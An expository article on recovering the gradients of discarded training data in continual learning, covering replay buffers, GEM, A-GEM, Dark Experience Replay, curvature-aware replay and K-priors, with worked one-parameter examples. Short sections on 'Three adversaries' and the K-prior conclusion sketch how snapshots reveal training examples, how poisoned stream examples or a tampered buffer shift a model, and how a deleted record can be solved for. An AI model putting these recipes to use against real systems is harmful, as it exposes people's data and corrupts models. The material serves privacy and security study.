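# Recovering the gradients of forgotten samples from small memories, and what this means for security

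## Forgotten samples, gradients and what a learner can keep

Gradient reconstruction means using the remaining traces of lost training data and of earlier models to compute the gradient that the data would produce. This is useful for machine learning systems that train on a stream, because they usually discard their examples while later training still depends on them. It also matters for security, because someone who obtains the same traces can sometimes recover the data or make the model lose what it learned. Researchers study these problems under separate names (continual learning, machine unlearning, privacy attacks, data poisoning), but a model with one parameter is enough to show most of the mathematics they share.

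### Why a saved gradient goes out of date

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as $\theta$. A training example is an input $x$ with a target $y$. The loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ measures how far the model's prediction for $x$ is from $y$. The gradient $\nabla\ell$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly steps in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\nabla\ell$, with a small step size $\alpha$. The total loss over many examples is the sum of their losses, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients.

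A model predicts $\theta x$, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(y - \theta x)^2$, and is trained on the example $x = 2$, $y = 6$, for which the best $\theta$ is 3. The gradient is $x(\theta x - y) = 4\theta - 12$, which is $-12$ at $\theta = 0$ and $+4$ at $\theta = 4$. Suppose the learner discards the example at $\theta = 0$ and keeps only the gradient, $-12$, and training on other data then moves $\theta$ to 4. A gradient descent step using the saved gradient would still raise $\theta$, although a step computed from the lost example would now lower it.

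One way around this is to never change the parameters permanently. In *Retrievable Gradients*, Su, Kang and colleagues (2026) compute a gradient for each document in a collection, all at one fixed setting of a small set of added parameters. When a question comes in, their system fetches the gradients of the relevant documents, takes one temporary step, answers, and restores the old setting. The stored gradients stay valid because the model always returns to the setting at which they were computed. An ordinary learner's parameters keep changing, so it has to recompute past gradients at each step. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) identify this as the bottleneck of their method.

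The other way is to store how the gradient changes. In the example it rises by 4 for every unit of $\theta$, and that 4 is the second derivative of the loss. A model with $d$ parameters has a $d \times d$ table of second derivatives, the Hessian, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much the slope for parameter $i$ changes as parameter $j$ moves. From $-12$ and 4, the learner can compute the correct gradient, $-12 + 4\theta$, at any $\theta$ without the example. This works for linear regression in general because its Hessian doesn't depend on $\theta$. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression*, write that Hessian as a product of the input features with themselves plus a constant.

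But the same two numbers also reveal the example, up to its sign. The first is $-xy$ and the second is $x^2$, so the example was either $(2, 6)$ or $(-2, -6)$. Individual examples are much harder to recover from sums over many examples, since two totals cannot determine a hundred unknowns.

Gradients are harder to recover for most models than for linear regression. Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes, has a Hessian that varies with $\theta$. With one parameter, $x = 2$ and the answer yes, the gradient at $\theta = 0$ is $-1$ and the second derivative is 1. Extrapolating from these to $\theta = 0.1$ gives $-0.9$, and the true value is $-0.9003$. Extrapolating to $\theta = 2$ gives $+1$, but the true value is about $-0.04$. The difference between the true gradient and the reconstructed one is the reconstruction error. Here it is tiny close to the parameter value where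 the learner stored the gradient and second derivative, but farther away it grows large enough to make the reconstruction useless. Some models with a varying Hessian still allow exact recovery in principle, given the right memory.

### Streams, and two ways to lose a sample

Online learning means updating the model as each example or small batch arrives, usually without revisiting earlier ones. Continual learning means learning a sequence of tasks, or a shifting distribution, while trying to retain what the model learned earlier. A spam filter that updates on every message, while the mail stays much the same, learns online but not continually. An image classifier that makes 170 passes over its first ten classes before training on the next ten learns continually but not online. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato combine the two by training a model on 20 tasks in order and showing it each example once.

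A forgotten sample is a training example that is no longer available. The learner may have discarded it because storage ran out or nobody planned to keep it, in which case the goal is to preserve the sample's influence. If somebody asked for the sample to be deleted, its influence must be removed too.

### Catastrophic forgetting and the first rehearsal methods

Neural networks that learn in sequence tend to lose old knowledge abruptly, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) are usually credited with drawing attention to it. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes McCloskey and Cohen's best-known experiment. They trained a network on the 17 addition facts involving one until it knew them all, then switched to the 17 facts involving two. Accuracy on the old facts fell from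 100% to 20% within five trials on the new ones, to 1% by the tenth, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually.

French attributes forgetting to shared weights, which also let a network generalise. Every fact is stored in the same parameters, so a step that fits the new facts also alters the old ones. Joint training would descend along the sum of the new gradient and the past gradient, which is the gradient of the loss on all earlier data, evaluated at the current parameters. Sequential training leaves out the past gradient. A network that loses a behaviour may still keep the underlying information. Hetherington and Seidenberg found in 1989 that a network which seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, although later work found cases where it could not.

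Around 1990, several groups tried to reduce forgetting by mixing old items in with the new ones, a method called rehearsal. Every scheme they tried for choosing the old items reduced forgetting. In 1995 Robins adapted rehearsal to the case where no old items survive. He fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs, and rehearsed on these pairs, which he called pseudopatterns. They represent the function the network has learned. French reports that pseudopatterns also reduced forgetting, though less than real items did.

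Language models now have the same problem. Su and colleagues continued training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on documents relevant to its test questions, and its average score fell from 31.4 to 29.6. A three-billion-parameter model fell from 44.2 to 40.9. Drifting weights are one explanation, but probably not a complete one, because training on the documents in instruction format raised both models' scores.

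Two figures recur in measurements of forgetting, both in the form that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave them. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, with $T$ tasks in all:

$$\text{final accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j} \qquad \text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

Final accuracy is the average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks since the learner finished each one, and a negative value means forgetting.

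Judging how well a learner retains old tasks requires both final accuracy and backward transfer. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network with no protection against forgetting on 20 tasks of handwritten digits, each at a different rotation. After one pass per task, it had a final accuracy of 0.53 and a backward transfer of $-0.08$. After five passes, these were 0.43 and $-0.40$. When the data were shuffled, the same network reached an accuracy of 0.83 after one pass and 0.89 after five. So the one-pass network forgot little mostly because it had not learned much to begin with. With five passes, the network learned each task well but later forgot much of it.

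Papers use different signs and baselines, so their tables are easy to misread. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports the change with its sign reversed, so lower is better. It also reports a separate forgetting score, which measures how far accuracy on a task has fallen from its best.

### What can be kept, and what it costs

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Model or 603 Exemplars*, trained ResNet32, an image classifier with 463,504 parameters, on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small colour pictures in 100 classes. Their setup is a convenient example for calculating how much memory each kind of stored material needs. An image takes one byte per colour value, a parameter takes four bytes, and the other materials take four bytes per number.

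| Material | What the learner stores | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw example | one image | 3 KB |
| Soft label | an old model's 100 class probabilities for one input | 0.4 KB |
| Synthetic point | one made-up input, in decimals | 12 KB |
| Snapshot | all parameters at one moment | 1.85 MB |
| Cached gradient | one slope per parameter, for one example | 1.85 MB |
| Curvature, diagonal only | one second derivative per parameter | 1.85 MB |
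| Curvature, full Hessian | all pairs of parameters | 859 GB |

Zhou and colleagues titled their paper "A Model or 603 Exemplars" because a saved model takes up as much memory as 603 images. They object that many methods kept old models without counting them as memory. When they gave iCaRL, which keeps images and a single model, as much extra memory for images as those old models took up, its average accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 62% to 70%. Saved models helped less than images when the memory budget was small, and more when it was large.

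A soft label takes almost no memory for this classifier, but it needs an input to go with it. It takes far more in a language model, where a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens requires 200 KB for every position in the text. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also point out that a learner that holds its old predictions fixed cannot improve on them, so it gives up any positive backward transfer.

Synthetic points range from Robins's random inputs to the memory vectors of Jung and colleagues, which the learner computes to reproduce the Hessian. They can also come from a generator, a second network that produces imitations of old data on demand. Whether a generator beats a buffer of real examples depends heavily on the data. *An analysis of best-practice strategies for replay and rehearsal in continual learning*, by Krawczyk and Gepperth, compares a buffer of 50 samples per class with several generators. On handwritten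 digits in five tasks, the buffer ended at 76% accuracy and the best generator at 93%. On photographs, which a fixed network had first turned into features, the buffer reached 62% and the best generator 44%.

Cached gradients look like the worst thing to keep, because one gradient takes 603 times the space of the image it came from. The gradients of all 50,000 images would fill 93 GB, against 154 MB for the images themselves. The ratio is far higher for large models, where the text behind a gradient may be a kilobyte or two. *Select or Project?* (2026) gives about 4.7 GB for one example's gradient in a model of 1.2 billion parameters, and *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) gives 16 GB for 8 billion parameters at half precision.

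Compression greatly reduces the memory needed to store gradients. Heo and colleagues project each gradient onto a limited number of directions and then keep little more than the sign of each coordinate. Their method uses under 16 KB per example and is competitive with methods that use over 100 times as much. However, they use it to find which training examples influenced a finished model, so the parameters are fixed and the stored gradients never go out of date.

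Storing this small network's curvature as a full Hessian would take over 5,000 times the space of the whole training set, so nobody does it. One common substitute, which Heo and colleagues also use, treats each layer separately and replaces its block of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to two million.

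### Deletion and differential privacy

European Union data protection law gives people a right to have an organisation erase their data. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) explains that deleting a record from a database does not remove its effect on models trained on it. Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never used the record. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data does this by definition, but often takes too much computation. Exact methods arrange the original training so that a partial rerun gives the same distribution of models as full retraining. Approximate methods allow some difference from retraining, and some of them limit it. Under $(\epsilon, \delta)$-certified removal, any result is about as likely from the unlearned model as from a retrained one, within limits set by $\epsilon$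 and $\delta$.

Differential privacy has a similar formula and promises something else. It limits, before anyone asks for deletion, how much a single record can affect the outcome of training. Take a randomised training algorithm $A$ and two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. The algorithm is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

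$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, including a record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%. With $\epsilon = 1$, it can multiply that probability by at most about 2.7. The outcome must include everything the adversary sees, so a guarantee for the final model alone does not give this bound against someone who also reads snapshots taken during training.

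### Three adversaries

What an adversary can do depends on what they hold, and the one-parameter model is enough to tell the cases apart.

An adversary with two or more snapshots of a model may want to recover its training data. If the learner starts at $\theta = 0$ and takes two steps on the example $(2, 6)$ with $\alpha = 0.1$, the parameter goes to 1.2 and then to 1.92. An adversary who sees these values and knows $\alpha$ can work out the two gradients, $-12$ and $-7.2$, and from their difference the second derivative, 4. These determine the example up to sign. Real updates mix many examples over many steps, so the adversary needs more help, such as a pair of versions from just before and just after a deletion, or a large supply of candidate texts. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses candidate texts. It computes each text's gradient for the last layer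 only, compresses it, and uses the results to select a training set.

In data poisoning, an adversary adds examples to the learner's training stream and may never see an old record. At $\theta = 3$, where the model fits the original example perfectly, the new example $(2, 0)$ has a gradient of 12, and one step lowers the parameter to 1.8. A learner that discarded the original example has nothing to offset this change. Knowing the current parameters and a few past points helps the adversary choose the most harmful example.

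An adversary who alters the buffer corrupts the data the learner keeps to prevent forgetting. If the adversary changes the stored label from 6 to $-6$, the entry's gradient at $\theta = 3$ goes from 0 to 24. As the learner repeatedly replays that entry, the parameter ends up near $-3$ unless new data oppose it, even though no bad example came in through the stream.

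## Experience replay and Gradient Episodic Memory

Nearly all methods for online continual learning keep a small sample of the old examples, called a rehearsal buffer (Urettini and Carta, *Online Curvature-Aware Replay*, 2025). The learner can compute a stored example's gradient at its current parameters, so the gradient doesn't go out of date as a saved one does. The reconstruction error comes from the examples the learner did not keep, because their gradients have to be estimated from the few in the buffer. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) similarly describes the buffer as an empirical estimate of the old data distribution.

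Suppose the one-parameter model has seen two examples, $(2, 6)$ and $(1, 1)$. Their gradients are $4\theta - 12$ and $\theta - 1$. The past gradient is their sum, $5\theta - 13$, which is $-3$ at $\theta = 2$. A learner with room for one example keeps one at random and doubles its gradient to make up for the other. This gives $-8$ or $+2$. The estimate is correct on average, but a learner that got $+2$ would move $\theta$ the wrong way. The typical error of a random sample is inversely proportional to the square root of its size, so a buffer four times as large halves the error.

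### Experience replay step by step

Experience replay is rehearsal from this buffer. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019) tested a version in which the learner takes ten new examples from the stream and draws ten at random from the buffer. It makes one gradient step on all twenty, then selects which of the new examples to store. The step follows the average of the new gradient $g$ and the buffer's gradient $m$. This half-and-half mixture underweights the past on a long stream. With 20 tasks of equal size, for example, joint training would give the first 19 tasks 95% of the weight.

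Reservoir sampling keeps a uniform random sample of a stream of unknown length. A learner with $M$ slots stores the first $M$ examples. For each later example, the $n$-th in the stream, the learner draws a random whole number from 1 to $n$. If the number is $M$ or less, the new example overwrites the slot with that number. Otherwise the learner discards it. Every example so far is then in the buffer with probability $M/n$. This holds for the newest example by construction. An older one was in the buffer with probability $M/(n-1)$ and stays there with probability $(n-1)/n$, so its probability is again $M/n$. Because these probabilities are equal, the buffer's gradient is correct on average. The equality depends on fair random draws, so an adversary who tampers with the sampler can bias the gradient without changing any stored example.

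Chaudhry and colleagues tested how small the buffer could be. They split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes, tuned their settings on three tasks, and trained a small image classifier in a single pass through the other 17. The classifier received the task number with each test image, so it only had to choose among five classes. Without a buffer, it reached 40.6% accuracy. Storing one image per class, 85 in all, raised this to 56.2%. With reservoir sampling and 13 images per class, a total of 1,105 or 2.6% of the training data, accuracy was 68.5%, about the same as the 68.3% from training on all the tasks together.

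That comparison somewhat favors replay, because the learner went over its stored images many times while the jointly trained network saw each image only once. On bird photographs, replay with ten images per class even beat joint training, 76.5% to 65.6%, probably for the same reason.

Reservoir sampling worked best with larger buffers but badly with the smallest one. With 85 slots and 85 classes, a random sample leaves out about 37% of the classes, so the estimate of the past gradient omits their contribution. The estimate is correct on average over all possible buffers, but this helps little when the learner has only one. At this size, a ring buffer, which reserves slots for each class and keeps the latest examples in them, reached 56.2% accuracy, compared with 53.1% for reservoir sampling. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest starting with reservoir sampling and switching to reserved slots once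 some class has only one example left in the buffer.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had ruled out training directly on the buffer because they expected the model to overfit to it. Chaudhry and colleagues checked this on rotated digits, with a buffer of ten images from the first task, one per digit. The network soon fitted all ten perfectly, and training on them alone cut its accuracy on the first task from 85% to 40%. But training on the ten images together with a second task always preserved first-task accuracy better than training on the second task alone. When the two rotations were similar, the new data also kept the network from overfitting to the ten images. When the rotations were very different, so that an upside-down 2 can look like a 5, the new data lowered first-task accuracy to 30%.

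Overfitting makes the buffer a worse estimate of the past gradient, even where it does little harm to accuracy. The estimate is correct on average only if the parameters do not depend on which examples the learner kept, and after many replays they do. Suppose the one-parameter learner keeps $(2, 6)$ and replays it until $\theta = 3$. The past gradient is then $5 \times 3 - 13 = 2$, because the learner still gets the discarded example wrong. But the buffer's gradient is 0, so further replay cannot correct the error.

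### The buffer's gradient as a constraint

In Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used the buffer only to check each step. A small step $-\alpha v$ changes the past loss by about $-\alpha\,(v \cdot p)$, where $p$ is the past gradient, so the past loss rises if $v \cdot p$ is negative. GEM keeps a separate set of examples for each earlier task and computes each set's gradient. If the new gradient has a negative inner product with any of these, GEM replaces it with the closest vector whose inner product with each of them is zero or positive. GEM finds this vector by solving a quadratic programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The programme has one variable per earlier task, so it stays small however many parameters the model has.

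GEM reached 86% accuracy after one pass through the 20 rotated-digit tasks, compared with 53% for an unprotected network, and its backward transfer was $+0.05$. After five passes it reached 89%, the same as training on shuffled data. These results are less impressive given that the buffer could hold 5,120 examples, about a quarter of the 20,000 in the stream. On CIFAR-100, with 50,000 images in the stream, GEM's accuracy rose from 49% with 200 stored images to 65% with 5,120.

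GEM needs a gradient for every earlier task at every step. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced the separate constraints with a single one. Their averaged version, A-GEM, computes one gradient $m$ from a random batch of the whole buffer. If $g \cdot m$ is zero or positive, the learner uses $g$ as it is. Otherwise it uses

$$\tilde{g} = g - \frac{g \cdot m}{m \cdot m}\, m.$$

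This removes the part of $g$ that points against $m$, so that $\tilde{g} \cdot m = 0$ and a small step leaves the buffer's loss unchanged. For example, let $g = (1, 0)$ and $m = (-1, 1)$. Then $g \cdot m = -1$ and $m \cdot m = 2$, so $\tilde{g} = (1, 0) + \frac{1}{2}(-1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)$.

On the 17 CIFAR-100 tasks, with 13 stored images per class, A-GEM reached 62.3% and GEM 61.2%. Elastic Weight Consolidation, which stores no examples and penalises changes to parameters important for earlier tasks, reached 42.4%, no better than an unprotected network (42.9%). Chaudhry and colleagues describe A-GEM as about 100 times faster than GEM, but the training times they list show it to be only 7 times faster on digits and 12 times faster on CIFAR-100.

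A-GEM's single constraint is also weaker than GEM's separate constraints for each old task, because it lets one old task get worse as long as the average loss over all old tasks does not rise. However, GEM's constraints can block a step that would have lowered the average loss. As the tasks accumulated, nearly every proposed step violated at least one of them.

### When the buffer misleads

The correction relies on $m$ resembling the true past gradient. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato state that the memory must be representative of the old examples and that the steps must be small enough for the loss to be nearly linear. In the example above, suppose the true past gradient is $p = (-1, -1)$. Then $g \cdot p = -1$ and $\tilde{g} \cdot p = -0.5 - 0.5 = -1$, so to first order the corrected step raises the past loss as much as the uncorrected one. It also makes only half as much progress on the new task,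 since $\tilde{g} \cdot g = 0.5$ and $g \cdot g = 1$.

In general, the correction changes the inner product with the past gradient by

$$\tilde{g} \cdot p - g \cdot p = -\frac{g \cdot m}{m \cdot m}\,(m \cdot p).$$

A-GEM corrects the update only when $g \cdot m$ is negative, so the change has the same sign as $m \cdot p$. The correction helps if the buffer's gradient is less than 90 degrees from the true one. At 90 degrees, as in the example, it has no effect on the past loss, and at larger angles it makes the past loss worse. With $p = (-1, -2)$, the corrected step raises the past loss 1.5 times as much as the uncorrected one. The length of $m$ cancels in the formula, so A-GEM needs only a rough direction from its buffer. Experience replay adds $m$ to the update, so it also needs the length to be about right.

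In the A-GEM experiments, Chaudhry and colleagues measured how much accuracy each method lost on its worst-affected CIFAR-100 task, on both the stored images and test images. GEM lost 5 points on the stored images and 14 on the test images, while A-GEM lost 15 on both. GEM's stricter constraints clearly protected the stored images, but hardly any of that protection carried over to the rest of the task, so the loss on the stored images understated how much GEM had forgotten.

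In the 2019 comparison, plain experience replay matched or beat A-GEM at most buffer sizes. On CIFAR-100 with 13 images per class, it reached 68.5% accuracy against A-GEM's 63.1%, and replay with a ring buffer took half as long to train. Chaudhry and colleagues found that A-GEM did not fully fit the examples in its buffer. A-GEM uses these examples only to keep its average loss on them from rising, so it learns less from them than replay, which trains on them directly.

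### Stored predictions

A-GEM's disadvantage is much larger on harder tests. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, split CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes and made 50 passes over each task. They tested the network on all ten classes without giving it the task number. A network that can classify only the last task's images scores about 20%, and joint training scores 92.2%. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent by the number of stored images.

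| Method | 200 | 500 | 5,120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | 20.0 | 22.7 | 22.0 |
| GEM | 25.5 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| Gradient-based Sample Selection | 39.1 | 49.7 | 67.3 |
| Experience replay | 44.8 | 57.7 | 82.5 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 61.9 | 70.5 | 83.8 |
| Dark Experience Replay++ | 64.9 | 72.7 | 85.2 |

GEM and A-GEM retain very little of the old tasks here, and a larger buffer doesn't help. Five thousand images are about a tenth of the training set and should give a good estimate of the past gradient, so the main cause is probably not a misleading buffer. It is more likely that the constraint is too weak. It stops the old loss from rising to first order, but each step has some length, so the small rises that the linear approximation ignores can add up over 50 passes. Experience replay pulls the old loss back down at every step. A-GEM did much better when the network received the task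 number and had only two classes to choose from, reaching 84% with 200 images.

Dark Experience Replay keeps an old prediction with each stored input. It stores the logits $z$, the raw scores that the network turns into class probabilities, as they were when the input entered the buffer. The learner then minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x, z)}\, \lVert z - h_\theta(x) \rVert^2,$$

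where $h_\theta(x)$ are the current logits, the average runs over the buffer, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the past. A label names only the correct class, but ten logits also show which other classes the old network found similar. To test whether this information matters, Buzzega and colleagues trained fresh networks on nothing but the finished buffers. Those that used the buffers with logits came out most accurate, especially when the buffers were small. The same pattern appears in the table, where logits add 17 points to experience replay with 200 images and about one point with 5,120.

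In some models, replacing labels with old predictions recovers the past gradient exactly. Dark Experience Replay does not aim for this, since it stores predictions throughout training, including poor early ones. Suppose the one-parameter learner stores the input 2 and its prediction, 5, when $\theta = 2.5$. With the same halved squared loss as before, this pair gives the gradient $4\theta - 10$, while the true label of 6 gives $4\theta - 12$. Replaying the pair therefore pulls $\theta$ towards 2.5 instead of 3. Buzzega and colleagues found that early predictions did not hurt accuracy in practice. Their second version, Dark Experience Replay++, also trains on the true labels in case the stored predictions are badly biased, and it did better at all three buffer sizes.

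### Buffers that match the gradient

If the buffer's purpose is to estimate a gradient, the learner could choose its examples for that purpose. Tiwari, Killamsetty and colleagues (2021), in *GCR*, do this with a coreset, a small weighted subset that stands in for a larger set. From a pool $D$ of examples with weights $w_i$, their method selects a subset $X$ of $K$ examples and new weights $\hat{w}_j \ge 0$ to minimise

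$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i \in D} w_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta) - \sum_{j \in X} \hat{w}_j \nabla \ell_j(\theta) \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \hat{w} \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error at the current parameters, and the second discourages the method from relying on a few heavily weighted examples. A greedy algorithm picks the examples, with an equal number from each class. Later training has to use the same example weights, because the match holds only with them.

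This objective falls short of matching the true past gradient in two ways. First, the pool consists of the previous buffer and candidates from the current task, because the older data are gone, so any error in the previous buffer carries over to the next. Second, the match holds only at the value of $\theta$ where the learner made the selection. In the two-example model, the past gradient at $\theta = 2$ is $-3$, and a buffer containing only $(2, 6)$ with a weight of 0.75 reproduces it exactly. At $\theta = 2.6$, the past gradient is 0, but the buffer gives $-1.2$.

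Even so, matching gradients seems to work. Tiwari and colleagues report gains of 2 to 4 percentage points over the best earlier methods when the learner can make several passes over each task, and up to 5 points on streams it sees once. The advantage grew with the number of tasks. But using gradients to choose examples doesn't always help. Gradient-based Sample Selection selects examples whose gradients differ from one another, and in the table above it did worse than a random sample at every buffer size. The sum of a diverse set of gradients isn't necessarily close to the past gradient.

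### Curvature-aware replay

Simple replay has held up well. Urettini and Carta cite a 2023 study by Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues in which most online methods failed to beat a simple replay baseline on some measures. But they also identify a weakness that a better sample would not remove. When a learner switches tasks, it is often near a minimum of the old loss, where even the true past gradient is close to zero. The new gradient then dominates the average, and the buffer's gradient becomes large enough to counter it only after accuracy on old tasks has already fallen. Researchers call this sudden drop and later recovery the stability gap.

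What the learner lacks at that moment is the curvature, which shows how quickly the old loss will rise in each direction. Urettini and Carta use it to rescale the step:

$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\,\big(F_N + (1 + \lambda) F_B + \tau I\big)^{-1} (g + m).$$

Here $F_N$ and $F_B$ are Fisher information matrices for the new batch and the buffer batch. A Fisher matrix measures how strongly the model's predictions change as its parameters move, and near a good fit it approximates the Hessian. The number $\lambda$ gives extra protection to predictions on the buffer, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\tau$ keeps the step from becoming too large in flat directions.

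Suppose $g = (1, 1)$, $m = (0, 0)$, $\alpha = \tau = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$. The buffer's curvature is 9 along the first parameter and 0 along the second, and we ignore the curvature of the new data. An unscaled step of $(-1, -1)$ raises the old loss by $\frac{1}{2} \times 9 \times 1^2 = 4.5$. The rescaled step, $(-0.1, -1)$, raises it by 0.045 and still moves the full distance along the second parameter, where the old loss is flat. A-GEM would take the unscaled step, because $g \cdot m = 0$.

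The full matrix is too large for a real network, so Urettini and Carta use the layer-by-layer approximation described earlier. On three image benchmarks, they report higher average accuracy throughout training than earlier methods. In a small test on handwritten digits, their learner showed no stability gap on the first task, while ordinary replay showed one at every change of task.

Several papers from 2026 pursue the same idea. *CGaLore* (2026), a method for updating speech recognition models, assumes that the old gradient is zero at the old optimum. The old loss then depends only on curvature, which the method estimates from some of the old data and uses to choose the directions of its updates. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) combines Fisher matrices with projection, but keeps only their diagonals to reduce computation, which may increase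 forgetting. In a small experiment, *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) measures how well simpler substitutes match the full Fisher matrix, with 1 meaning a perfect match apart from overall scale. The diagonal scored about 0.09, and the identity matrix, which is equivalent to using no curvature, scored about 0.01. Training with the diagonal caused less forgetting than training with no curvature, but more than training with the full matrix.

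### Replay in language models

Text takes up little storage, so when a language model's old data are missing, it is more often because a developer is adapting a model whose training data somebody else holds than because there was no space to keep them. When the old text is available, training on it again mainly requires extra computation.

*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) combines replay with a method called Reptile. The learner takes several ordinary steps and then moves its starting parameters only part of the way towards the result. This favours parameters at which different batches have similar gradients. To see why, take two batches with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ and Hessians $H_1$ and $H_2$. After a step on the first batch, the gradient of the second is about $g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1$, so the two steps together move the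 parameters by

$$-\alpha(g_1 + g_2) + \alpha^2 H_2 g_1.$$

Averaged over both orders of the batches, the last term is $\frac{\alpha^2}{2}(H_2 g_1 + H_1 g_2)$, which equals $\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\nabla(g_1 \cdot g_2)$. It pushes the parameters towards a larger inner product between the two gradients. Ordinary training has this term too, but Reptile can give it more weight by taking large trial steps and keeping only a fraction of the total movement. If one batch is old and the other new, this is the same inner product that GEM is designed to keep from going negative. GEM changes the step when the gradients conflict, while Reptile pushes the parameters towards values where they conflict less. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting* (2018) had already made aligning gradients a goal of continual learning, with Meta-Experience Replay.

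The 2025 experiments trained a one-billion-parameter model on a sequence of three tasks, and a further test extended the sequence to five. Most methods led to more forgetting with the added tasks. Plain sequential training and Reptile without replay both got much worse, as expected, because aligning batches of new text with one another involves no estimate of the past gradient. Reptile combined with a replay rate of 50% held up best and produced negative forgetting, meaning that performance on earlier tasks improved as training went on.

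## Knowledge-adaptation priors: when the past gradient can be recovered exactly

A replay buffer only gives an estimate of the past gradient, but for some models the learner can compute it exactly from the old inputs and the parameters at which training on them ended, without the old labels. Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan and Siddharth Swaroop showed this in 2021 with a method called knowledge-adaptation priors, or K-priors. Swaroop (2022), in *Probabilistic Continual Learning using Neural Networks*, derives the result step by step and tests it on several kinds of change to a trained model. A K-prior is a term that the learner adds to the loss on new data to replace the loss on the old data.

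### Two penalties

The exact result holds for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. Such a model computes a score $f_i(\theta) = \phi_i^\top\theta$ for input $i$, where $\phi_i$ is a fixed list of features, and turns the score into a prediction $h(f_i(\theta))$. The prediction is the score itself in linear regression and the probability $1/(1 + e^{-f})$ in logistic regression. With the usual loss for each model, the gradient for one example is the prediction error times the features, $\phi_i\,[h(f_i(\theta)) - y_i]$.

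Suppose the learner trained on the old data by minimising

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \ell\big(y_i, h(f_i(\theta))\big) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The last term is a ridge penalty, which keeps the parameters small, and $\lambda$ is its weight. Let $\theta_*$ be the parameters that minimise $L$. The K-prior is

$$K(\theta) = \sum_{i \in M} \ell\big(h(f_i(\theta_*)), h(f_i(\theta))\big) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_*\rVert^2,$$

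where $M$ is the set of inputs in memory. The sum penalises changes to the model's predictions at those inputs. It is the old loss with soft labels, the old model's predictions, in place of the true labels. The other term penalises moving away from the old parameters. The learner can compute the soft labels from the snapshot $\theta_*$ whenever it needs them, so it doesn't have to store labels of any kind.

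### Why the labels drop out

When the memory contains all the old inputs, the gradient of the K-prior is

$$\nabla K(\theta) = \sum_i \phi_i\big[h(f_i(\theta)) - h(f_i(\theta_*))\big] + \lambda(\theta - \theta_*).$$

Adding and subtracting the true label $y_i$ inside each bracket, and then regrouping, gives

$$\nabla K(\theta) = \underbrace{\sum_i \phi_i\big[h(f_i(\theta)) - y_i\big] + \lambda\theta}_{\nabla L(\theta)} \;-\; \underbrace{\Big(\sum_i \phi_i\big[h(f_i(\theta_*)) - y_i\big] + \lambda\theta_*\Big)}_{\nabla L(\theta_*)\,=\,0}.$$

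The first group is the past gradient, including the ridge penalty. The remaining group is that gradient evaluated at the old optimum $\theta_*$, and it is zero because $\theta_*$ minimises $L$. So the K-prior's gradient equals the past gradient at every $\theta$, and minimising the new loss plus $K$ gives the same model as retraining on all the data.

The learner can do without the labels because each one enters the gradient only through $-y_i\phi_i$, which doesn't change with $\theta$. All that matters is the total, $\sum_i y_i\phi_i$, and the zero gradient at $\theta_*$ determines it:

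$$\sum_i y_i\phi_i = \sum_i \phi_i\, h(f_i(\theta_*)) + \lambda\theta_*.$$

An attacker who has a model from before and after a deletion can use the same condition to solve for the missing record.

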